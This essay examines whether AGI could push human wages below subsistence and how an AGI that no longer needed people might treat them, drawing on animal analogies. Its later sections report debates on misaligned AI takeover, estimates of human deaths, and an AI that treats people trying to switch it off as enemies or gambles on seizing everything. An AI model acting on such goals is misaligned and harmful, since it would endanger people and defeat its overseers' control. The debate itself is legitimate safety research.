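The machine is far better at both tasks, but the person should write the letters because they give up less by doing so. A machine-made letter costs $0.05, so nobody will pay a person more than $0.50 for a day's ten letters. An employer who pays $0.45 frees machine time worth $0.50, so both sides gain, as the principle of comparative advantage predicts.

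But if a day's food and the land to live on cost $5, the worker is $4.55 short every day. Comparative advantage guarantees that trade is worthwhile, but the wage may still be too low to live on. *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* makes the same objection and adds that the principle leaves open how many jobs will remain and who will get the gains.

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, explains why wages might stay too low to live on. When all workers are human, such wages cannot last, because workers die and employers have to pay more for those who remain. AGIs need only electricity and hardware, so they could keep working for less than people need to survive. Machines would make food cheaper to grow, but they would not necessarily make land cheaper. The same land could be used for computers, and if enough AGIs were running,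 their owners could outbid people who wanted to grow food on it.

Horses lost their jobs in much the same way, once their work was worth less than their keep.

### If computing power stays scarce

The economics blogger Noah Smith (2024) accepts in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that AI may become better than people at every task. He argues that people could still earn good wages because the supply of computing power, which AI needs and people do not, is limited.

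In his example, an AI doctor uses one unit of compute to provide an appointment worth $1,000, while a human doctor provides one worth $200. The same unit of compute could do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering. Using it for the appointment would lose $1,000, so the human doctor gets the work. Machine time was cheap in the example of the letters, but here it is expensive because the compute always has a more valuable use. Smith adds that AI could make people so rich that they would happily pay a human doctor $2,000.

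One objection is that compute will become too cheap for this to matter. Smith replies that more AI would mean more wealth, which would create more demand for AI, so its time would always be valuable. This seems to explain why people would have some work, but it does not show that the work would pay well. Suppose companies built so many chips that the compute for one AI doctor's appointment could earn only $100 elsewhere. If that appointment were as good as five human ones, nobody would pay a human doctor more than $20 for an appointment.

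A person's wage therefore cannot stay above the cost of the compute that would do the same work. A September 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* found that the price of a given level of AI performance had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023 on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. At that pace, a task that costs $200 in compute today would cost $0.50 in a little over two years. However, benchmarks are much narrower than jobs, and the pace could slow.

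Smith's view is better supported for the next few years. Another Epoch report, from October 2026, estimated that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million advanced AI agents at once. That is too few to replace the world's more than 3.5 billion workers, even if each agent could do a person's job around the clock. But the same chips could run billions of agents on smaller, more efficient models.

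### Why land could push wages down

Barnett's case for lower wages does not depend on cheap compute alone. He uses a standard formula for a country's output:

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c

Here Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, and W is land, which stands for anything essential that investment cannot increase. The exponents a, b and c add up to 1. In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more worker, which is a × Y ÷ L. An AGI that can do any job counts as an extra worker.

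With invented exponents of 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land, the formula gives these results:

| What changes, with land fixed | Wage compared with today |
|---|---|
| 100 times the labour | 16% |
| 100 times the labour and capital | 63% |
| 100 times the labour and capital, and technology twice as productive | 126% |
| 10,000 times the labour and capital, and technology twice as productive | 80% |

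Wages can rise if technology improves fast enough, and Barnett thinks they might for many years after AGI arrives. But he doubts technology can improve forever. Growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once improvement slows, limited land and energy would hold wages down, as limited land did for most people before the Industrial Revolution.

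He guesses there is a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100. He thinks the ultimate limits of technology are still far off, so they cannot justify the first figure. That figure depends on companies multiplying AGIs much faster than anyone can build railways and factories, though AGIs might help build those too.

Smith agrees with part of this. When he reposted his essay on his blog, Noahpinion, in 2026, he added that his argument works only if something limits AI without also limiting people. Energy and land do not qualify, because people need them too. He wrote that AI owners might bid up energy prices until people could not afford food, and that competition for scarce resources had sent horses "to the glue factory". He thinks the soaring cost of chip factories will probably limit AI before energy does. He also supports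 some limits on data centres and expects most governments to step in before people starve. Smith and Barnett therefore disagree less about the economics than about how soon land and energy will become the main constraint.

### Restrepo's model

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Yale economist Pascual Restrepo models an economy in which AGI can do any kind of work with a finite amount of compute, and the amount of compute grows without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, which must eventually increase for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which can stay fixed without stopping growth. He suggests literature, hospitality and design as possible examples of supplementary work.

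In the model, computers eventually do all kinds of bottleneck work. People could not specialise in some bottleneck tasks and leave the rest to AGI, because the supply of human work is fixed and would hold back growth. Some people may still do bottleneck work alongside the computers, and their wage depends on how much compute they save:

wage = value of a unit of compute × units of compute needed to do the same work

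This rule sets the $0.50 limit in the letters example, since ten letters take a hundredth of a machine's $50 day. People doing supplementary work that computers have left to them earn less than the formula gives, because companies would automate the work at a higher wage. If matching an hour of work by Smith's human doctor took a fifth of a unit of compute, the limit would be $400, more than the $200 of value she produces.

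As compute grows, wages level off while output keeps rising, so labour's share of national income falls toward zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second. Eight billion brains would perform at most about 10^28, whereas computers might one day reach 10^54. Today's computers perform only about 10^21, far less than all human brains combined.

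Restrepo argues that workers as a group would nevertheless earn at least as much as they did before AGI, because some of them could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. A competitive economy would not keep them in jobs where they produced less than that. He acknowledges that this works only if compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. If the zone needs land, its members have to outbid the AGI economy for it. He replies that total income from wages, land and other resources would still rise, but workers who own no land might not share in it.

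In *Discussion*, a response published alongside the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) call the gain to workers "much less assured". Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has no automation, but today's workers already use a great deal of it. In the past, wages have fallen when machines took over workers' most skilled tasks. Thompson and colleagues also think the owners of AI could gain enough political power to stop paying workers what their work is worth.

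They doubt that compute will keep growing as Restrepo assumes. Microprocessors improved by 52% a year from 1994 to 2003, but by only 4% a year from 2015 to 2018. They also cite a study that found that, for many tasks computer vision could already do, human workers would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. Epoch has measured a much steeper fall, but only in the cost of running AI models, which is one of the costs of automating a job.

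Restrepo suggests sharing the income from compute through a universal income or by treating compute as a public resource. He also worries about people's sense of purpose, because the economy would collapse if it lost half its workers today, but after AGI "we would not be missed".

### Do states and companies look after people only because they need them?

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that governments build schools and roads largely because educated, healthy people produce more and pay more tax. Companies offer good pay because they need skilled staff. People can also threaten those in power by voting or rebelling. If AI did the work, governments and companies would lose the economic reason to invest in people. Some parents might still want human teachers, but Drago and Laine expect governments to have less reason to pay for schools.

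They compare this to the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies. A ruler funded by oil does not need taxpayers. They expect AI to have a stronger effect, because oil states still need people to run the wells, the army and the civil service.

Oil wealth does not always have this effect. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned a little over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think rulers set policy according to the threats they see to their power. The Sultan of Oman took power in 1970, during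 a rebellion in the province of Dhofar, so he had good reason to win people over. A ruler with an army of loyal machines would have less to fear from a rebellion, and so less reason to win people over.

Norway also gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil, and its people live very well. It had a long-established parliament and good schools before it found oil, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a windfall. But Norway still needs its workers, so it has never faced the situation that Drago and Laine describe.

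Drago and Laine go too far when they write that powerful actors do not care about people "out of the goodness of their heart". For sixty years, Britain paid to suppress other countries' slave trades, with little to gain. Many countries also support people who will never work again, such as pensioners and severely disabled people. But pensioners vote, and workers expect to become pensioners, so this support may depend partly on most people still having jobs.

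*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, makes a broader version of the argument that also covers culture. They think economies and governments have served people partly because they needed people as workers, customers, soldiers and officials. Companies and governments that rely more on AI may outcompete others, so people could lose influence without any AI seizing power. Losses in one area could speed up losses in another, for example if companies that profit from AI lobby governments to remove limits on it. The paper quotes a similar scenario by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, in which automated companies prefer to trade with one another because it is faster, until they form an economy that can run without people.

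*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this and similar scenarios for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. The assumption is open to doubt, because advanced chips depend on stable governments, international trade and customers with money. If wages collapsed and voters turned against AI, progress might slow long before people lost control. Drago and Laine expect companies and governments to trade with one another instead, which could keep money flowing to AI developers even if ordinary customers were poor.

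### Which differences from horses would last?

**Preference for people.** Brynjolfsson and McAfee think human jobs are best protected by customers' wish to have people do some of them, such as acting, coaching and teaching. Restrepo doubts this, asking whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked a human touch. Thompson and colleagues reply that machines could hardly replace athletes, because spectators care about human struggle and achievement. In the buyer's-choice model, this preference is part of q. With machine service at $0.50 a day, customers would pay a person $5 if human service were worth over $4.50 more to them.

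A preference for human workers could outlast the economic need for them, but it would not keep everyone employed. Horses kept the jobs for which people particularly wanted horses, such as racing, and there were far fewer of these than there had been on farms. Customers would also need income from a source other than their own work.

Unlike horses, people can own capital, such as shares in AI companies, data centres and land. Bostrom regarded this as a major difference, since an economy run by machines could make the machines' owners enormously rich. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect wages to collapse while living standards rise, because people also have income from investments and other sources. They published this on the website of their company, Mechanize, which aims to automate work, so they have an interest in reassuring people.

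If human labour lost its value, property would keep its own, and many kinds of property would become more valuable. But most people own very little. Brynjolfsson and McAfee cite the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorest half of a population generally owns little more than 5% of its wealth. At a 5% return, someone would need $36,500 in savings to cover living costs of $5 a day. Ownership also depends on courts and police to enforce it, and Barnett does not rule out that people could lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution.

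Voters can give themselves a share of the income from property they do not own individually. Alaskans voted two to one for a fund that invests part of the state's oil money. In 2014 it paid each eligible resident $1,884, just enough to cover expenses of $5 a day for a year. If AGI made the economy a hundred times larger, a 1% tax would raise as much as everyone's combined income today.

Drago and Laine worry that a country that taxed AI to pay for a universal income would fall behind its rivals, but a tax of 1% would be a small handicap. The greater danger is that governments would stop listening to voters. People without jobs would keep the legal right to vote, but that right is useful only if officials obey the result. Officials have had good reason to obey it while they needed people's taxes, labour and military service.

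Unlike horses, people can pass laws that reserve jobs for humans, tax automation or limit the land and energy that data centres use. Legislators sometimes block a substitute before it is a serious competitor, as some American states did when they banned cultivated meat to protect ranchers. But hostile laws did not stop margarine, and AI labour could have an even greater price advantage. Laws also need people with the power to enforce them, so they offer the best protection if legislators pass them while workers still have economic influence.

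**Refusal and revolt.** Brynjolfsson and McAfee expect that people, unlike horses, would not accept irrelevance quietly. Strikes would fail first, because an employer who does not need workers loses nothing when they stop work. Enslaved people who fled plantations in Brazil and the American South weakened their owners because the owners depended on their labour. Unemployed people could still riot or occupy buildings, which would frighten governments as long as soldiers and police were human and might refuse to shoot. If machines replaced the soldiers and police, a revolt would be much less likely to succeed.

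**Design of the machines.** Horses had no say in the design of tractors, but people can still decide what AI systems will do, whom they will obey and how widely to share control of them. Drago and Laine want developers to build AI that makes workers more productive, and later AI that serves each user's interests, so that power does not collect in a few companies and governments. A few companies now make most of these decisions, and competition pushes them toward automation. AGI could also take over the research, as it does in part of Restrepo's model, and people would then have less control over later designs. But people's earlier choices could still matter after human work has lost its value, if AGI goes on caring about people as its designers intended.

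## How might an AGI treat people it did not need?

Companies or governments might keep control of AGI after it had made human work worthless, and people would then depend on its owners. If nobody controlled it, people would depend on the goals it had acquired in training. Some AI researchers look at how people treat animals for clues to how an AGI might treat people. When they ask whether an AGI would care about people, they mean whether it would give up anything for people's sake, which it could do without having feelings.

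### Exploitation and care

Exploitation, or profiting at someone's expense, can end because the exploited are no longer needed. That doesn't mean anyone will care about them, in the sense of giving weight to their interests even when there is no profit in it. When tractors replaced horses for ploughing, many owners sold the horses for slaughter. The US government, by contrast, pays for the upkeep of the research chimpanzees it retired.

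The egg industry shows how badly people can treat animals they have no use for. Male chicks of laying breeds cannot lay eggs and grow too slowly to be worth raising for meat, so hatcheries kill about seven billion of them a year, usually on the day they hatch. Farmers keep the females fed and warm for more than a year because they want the eggs.

An AGI that did not need human labour would have no reason to enslave people and no economic reason to keep them healthy. It might still find other uses for them, such as experimental subjects, just as drug companies still use monkeys in research where no substitute works.

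### What happens to animals that nobody needs

Some animals that people no longer need become companions, and an AGI might treat people the same way. *The Big AI Risk We're Not Talking About*, published by the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, argues that AI is more likely to domesticate people than to destroy them, much as people turned wolves into dogs. There are hundreds of millions of dogs and perhaps 250,000 wolves. But breeders shaped dogs to suit human taste, and many bulldogs struggle to breathe as a result. Owners also decide whether a dog may have puppies, and American shelters put down hundreds of thousands of unwanted dogs and cats a year.

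People leave other animals alone, which can be enough for them to recover. Humpback whales in the south-western Atlantic increased from about 450 in the 1950s to about 25,000 once whalers stopped killing them. Leaving animals alone protects them only while nobody wants their habitat.

Most wild animals have lost land to people who did not wish them harm. Farming takes up nearly half of the world's habitable land. By a 2018 estimate, wild mammals make up about 4% of the total weight of mammals, and people and livestock make up the rest.

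Finally, people can stop breeding an animal, as they did with farm horses. People decide for themselves whether to have children, so an AGI could end human births only by preventing them or making children unaffordable, but it would not have to kill anyone. If women had one child each on average, each generation would be about half the size of the last, and eight billion people would become about eight million in ten generations, or roughly 300 years.

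### Highways, gorillas and chickens

In the documentary *iHuman* (2019), Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, said that people feel a lot of affection for animals, but when they want to build a highway between two cities, "we are not asking the animals for permission". He expected AGIs acting on their own behalf to treat people the same way by default.

Sutskever's example also shows that a little affection for animals can change how people build a road, even if it doesn't change their decision to build it. In Banff National Park in Canada, engineers put fences and wildlife crossings along the Trans-Canada Highway, and collisions with large animals fell by more than 80%. The animals had no say, and drivers benefited too, but the animals can now cross the highway.

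According to *The Selfish Machine*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the term "gorilla problem" for the prospect of depending on a smarter being. Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival now depends on people.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work that led to modern AI, has used animal comparisons to warn about AI. In April 2025 he compared it to a cute tiger cub that might turn on its owner (Nolan, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*). He has also said that anyone who wants to know what it is like to live under a more intelligent species should ask a chicken. By June 2026 he was saying that people were creating new beings that would soon be much smarter than humans (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*).

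The columnist Monte Dwyer, who grew up on a poultry farm, disputes the chicken comparison. In *Happy as Larry. Either way, AI will feed the chooks*, Dwyer (2026) says that battery hens are mostly happy, because only well-kept hens lay at the best rate. That is doubtful, since many hens break bones while laying about 300 eggs a year. Dwyer also assumes that the farmer needs the hens, so the argument would not reassure people whose work had become obsolete. They would be more like the gorilla, or the elk beside the highway.

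### The argument from indifference

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the most pessimistic case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They write about superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at all intellectual work. They expect training to give such a system strange goals that its makers did not choose and do not understand. They do not think it would hate people or want to dominate them. Mindplex's critical review, *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine*, quotes their explanation that "we are made of atoms they could use for something else".

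Soares (2023) argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy and matter, so a system that pursued one without caring about people would keep building, and people would die as a side effect. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, for example, the Earth would freeze. Soares adds that the system would have a reason to kill people deliberately, because people who had built one superintelligence could build another to compete with it.

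Soares then considers the objection that there are still plenty of horses. He replies that horses lost their economic value, and the ones that remain are there because some people like them. He expects cattle to follow, and thinks their numbers might collapse once companies can grow meat from cells. Yudkowsky and Soares add in *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?*, on their book's website, that if the human population fell as steeply as the horse population did, it would be the worst event in history. They also think people would have kept even fewer horses if they could have bought artificial ones that were cheaper, more affectionate and more fun to ride.

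The comparison with cattle is weaker than it looks, because a calf that nobody breeds loses nothing, and cattle might be better off if there were fewer of them and nobody slaughtered them. The comparison is strongest for animals already alive when their owners stop needing them.

### Would kindness be cheap?

Paul Christiano, who once led an OpenAI team working on making AI do what people intend, replied to Soares in 2023 that a superintelligence would give up almost nothing by sparing people. He guessed that killing everyone would increase its resources by between a billionth and a trillionth. Sparing people would mainly delay it, probably by about a month, while it built its industry without wrecking the Earth. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people willingly spend far more than that on endangered species, distant strangers and gods they do not believe in.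 So even a tiny amount of care for people could be enough for a superintelligence to spare them.

One of Soares's own figures supports Christiano's argument. Soares recalled, without checking, that burning all the living things on a square metre of land would yield about ten times the energy the land receives from sunlight in a day. A system that expected to run for thousands of years would gain only about ten days' worth of sunlight by burning them.

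In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky responded to the argument that an AGI would spare people because doing so would take few of its resources. The Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky calculated that the same fraction of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's fortune was about $77, and pointed out that Arnault will not send you $77 just because he can afford it. But Arnault's family and company pledged €200 million to rebuild Notre-Dame. Rich people give almost nothing to most strangers and a great deal to the few things they value, so the small amount of resources needed to spare people helps only if an AGI values them at all.

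Soares objected instead that a small amount of care would probably take the wrong form. An AI might grant every wish a person made, including fatal ones, or it might alter people to suit its taste and preserve them that way. He suspected that people would do something similar to a young alien species, teaching it the meaning of friendship instead of giving it what it wanted. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to how even committed conservationists might remove parasites and deadly mosquitoes from nature if they could.

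Christiano replied that someone who wants to help a weaker being can ask it what it wants, and can stop if it hates the result. An AI would then not need to understand people's deepest wishes exactly to care for them without killing them. This is a good answer for beings that can talk. During the exchange, Soares moved slightly towards thinking that a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with its makers' intentions, might keep people alive and distort them instead of killing them.

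A reader of Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gave an example of an AI that cares enough about people to spare their lives but not to do anything more for them. The AI loses one point for each person it kills, gains 10 points for each star it gives to people, and gains 1,000 for each star it uses itself. Killing eight billion people would lose it as many points as giving up eight million stars, so it would spare them. But it would never give them a star, because it would gain 990 more points by using the star itself. The reader thought there was only about a 1% chance that training would produce such goals.

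Nobody in this debate claims that people would be safe just because being kind to them would take few resources. Christiano himself put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50%. He thought people were most likely to die because AI systems were fighting each other, since a delay of a few days could make one system lose the war. A weaker AI might also kill people to gain control.

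Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, later published more detailed guesses by Ryan Greenblatt, one of its researchers. Assuming that misaligned AI has taken over, he thinks there is about an 85% chance that it would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and about an 80% chance that such a motive would be enough to protect them from its industrial expansion. Together these give about a 70% chance that the AI would have such a motive and that it would be enough to protect people from the expansion. He then estimates how likely each cause is to wipe out humanity.

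| Cause | Chance of human extinction after a takeover |
|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% |
| AI with a motive to kill people | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if expansion has not killed everyone | 5% |

Greenblatt rounds the total to 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, so on average about half of humanity would die. He calls these notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, and the figures are opinions. Still, they show that two people who agree about kindness that takes few resources can expect a catastrophe.

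### Did people become kinder as kindness became cheaper?

Average income has roughly tripled since 1961, so a rich shopper today could spare animals with less sacrifice than a shopper could then. Over the same period, meat output rose more than fivefold, and output per person doubled as greater wealth let people buy more of what they already wanted.

Christiano is still right that people spend more than a millionth of their resources on weaker beings. Governments and charities spend roughly $20 billion a year on protected areas, nearly 200 millionths of world output. Campaigns for farmed animals receive a few hundred million dollars, or a few millionths. The conservation spending has saved some wild species, but the campaigns have not stopped the growth in slaughter. In the model of one buyer's choice, the moral cost m is above zero for most people but smaller than the pleasure of eating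 meat. An AGI would presumably not want to eat people, so it may treat them more as we treat wild species than as we treat farmed animals.

The killing of male chicks is a closer test of whether people will be kind when it costs little, because nobody wants the chicks. Hatcheries can now identify male embryos and discard the eggs before they hatch, which adds only a cent or two to the price of each egg. Most of the world's hatcheries still kill the chicks, partly because a hatchery that paid for the technology alone would lose customers to cheaper rivals. Germany solved this problem by banning the practice from 2022. Competing AI systems could face the same problem. Sparing people might take almost no resources overall, but still enough to make any system that did it alone fall behind in a race.

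### An AGI with human social instincts

In the Future of Life Institute interview *Brain-like AGI and why it’s Dangerous* (2025), Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies the safety of AI that works like a brain, distinguishes two ways to build such an AGI. With a controlled AGI, designers would choose a specific goal and try to make the system pursue it. A social-instinct AGI would instead have something like the inborn drives that lead people to feel compassion, friendship and a sense of fairness.

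Byrnes thinks that one part of the brain learns, and another part, including the hypothalamus and brainstem, sends signals that make some experiences rewarding and others unpleasant. *Social drives 1* (2025) describes how this could produce sympathy. Seeing a friend suffer triggers an unpleasant signal, so people want to relieve the suffering. But they can also stop the signal by looking away, by persuading themselves that the sufferer is fine, or by coming to see the sufferer as an enemy, an automaton or somebody unimportant. Byrnes gives indifference to the suffering of slaves as an example. The meat eaters who credited a cow with less of a mind before a meal may have been doing something similar.

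Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever pay attention to suffering than that they ignore it, because looking away is so easy. Part of his answer is a second drive, which makes it pleasant to imagine being admired for one's compassion. That drive would protect people from an AGI only if the AGI wanted their good opinion, or that of somebody who cared about them.

Copying these instincts could also go wrong in ways that have no close human parallel. An AGI that thought thousands of times faster than people might not recognise them as beings like itself. It might also regard people who tried to switch it off as enemies, and the same instincts can make an enemy's suffering pleasant. Sympathy can be dangerous even when it works, because it pushes people towards making others feel better against their will. Byrnes's examples include slipping antidepressants into an unhappy person's drink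 and, historically, lobotomies.

The protection such instincts would give depends on why people's treatment of others improved. If people mostly stopped using animals when a substitute made stopping convenient, an AGI with the same instincts might neglect people while sparing them was inconvenient and become generous afterwards. Sparing people would be inconvenient early on, during the takeover and the race to expand, and few might survive to benefit from the later generosity.

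If moral change has ended profitable exploitation, moral instincts matter more. Britain gave up an estimated 1.8% of its national income for sixty years to suppress the slave trade. Greenblatt thinks an AGI would lose under a billionth of its resources by sparing people, so Britain's share was about 18 million times larger. Even if the British figure is several times too high, an AGI with a small fraction of that commitment would keep people alive.

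However, slave traders had the same instincts as abolitionists. Campaigners and formerly enslaved people had to persuade the public that slavery was wrong, and an AGI with human instincts might need other minds to argue with it too. Abolitionists also believed that the people they helped were children of the same God, and no country has made a comparable sacrifice for animals. So an AGI's treatment of people would depend a great deal on whether it classed them as its fellows or as another species.

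At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Hinton said that the only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby and its mother, and he suggested building something like maternal instincts into AI. Mothers make great sacrifices for their children, but some parents have given up their children when keeping them was too hard. In mid-nineteenth-century Milan, parents left roughly a third of newborns at the foundling home, many because they were too poor to keep them, though some later came back for their children.

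### What people can do that animals could not

The first reply to all these comparisons is that people can choose an AGI's values. Sutskever said that evolution would favour AI systems that put their own survival first. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich examine a similar claim, that AI systems will evolve by natural selection and so acquire drives for survival and dominance. They reply that natural selection produced people and gorillas but does not produce AI, which need not want to dominate anyone. Dogs are an encouraging precedent, because breeders chose them for friendliness.

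This reply weakens the argument from dominance more than the argument from indifference. A system without evolved aggression might also lack evolved sympathy, and Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires only the lack of sympathy. Byrnes agrees with them on this point, predicting in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* that superintelligence would be callous unless researchers invent new methods. That is why he wants to know how human sympathy works.

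Today's language models give the optimists some evidence. Developers train them on human writing and then reward them for being helpful and considerate, which seems a more direct way to produce kindness than evolution. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that good behaviour in training is weak evidence of what a system would do with far more power and options. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* accepts that people would find it harder to predict how alien motives apply in new situations, but treats this as a different problem from the central one in Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

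The other reply is that people can bargain and make laws while they still have something to offer. The philosopher Will MacAskill told Wiblin that developers should train AI systems to be very risk-averse, pay them for their work, and create institutions that let people make credible contracts with them. To see why risk aversion would help, suppose an AI has a 5% chance of seizing everything, and people offer it 1% of the world's resources if it cooperates. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, it would gamble, because 5% of everything is more than 1%. If it values them by their square root, it would accept, because the offer is worth 0.1 (√0.01) and the gamble is worth only 0.05.

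No animal could make such an offer. But contracts also need somebody to enforce them after the weaker side has lost its bargaining power. In the 1868 Treaty of Fort Laramie, the United States guaranteed the Black Hills to the Sioux. Prospectors found gold there in 1874, and Congress took the land in 1877. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million in compensation, which the Sioux have refused because they want the land. The treaty did not stop the government from taking the land, but it gave the Sioux a legal claim that courts recognised a century later, because those courts still existed and still felt bound by the treaty.

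### How much one species can show

Christiano argues that an AGI might be kind to people if this took few resources, partly because the only species ever to reach human intelligence cares at least a little about weaker beings. He answers the objection that people are simply admiring their own peculiarities by noting that any species about to build a powerful AI would ask whether the AI would be kind, so the question does not favour humans. As Christiano understands him, Yudkowsky thinks human kindness came from accidents of history, such as people's need to trade favours. Christiano replies that if many different accidents can produce kindness, other minds will probably have had some of them too.

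One case is too few to settle this statistically. If we start by treating every possible share of kind species, from none to all, as equally likely, then seeing one kind species leaves a 95% range of about 16% to 99% for that share. This is enough to reject the idea that kindness is almost impossible, but only if AGI comes from a process similar enough to human evolution to count as a draw from the same pool. Yudkowsky thinks it does not, and nobody has yet built an AGI to test this.

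Human treatment of animals is more informative about an AGI with copied human instincts, because the same instincts would shape its behavior. But people with much the same instincts can grow up in communities that have eaten no meat for centuries or grow up running slaughterhouses. Copying the instincts would therefore not determine how an AGI treated people, and its makers would still have to decide what it learned.
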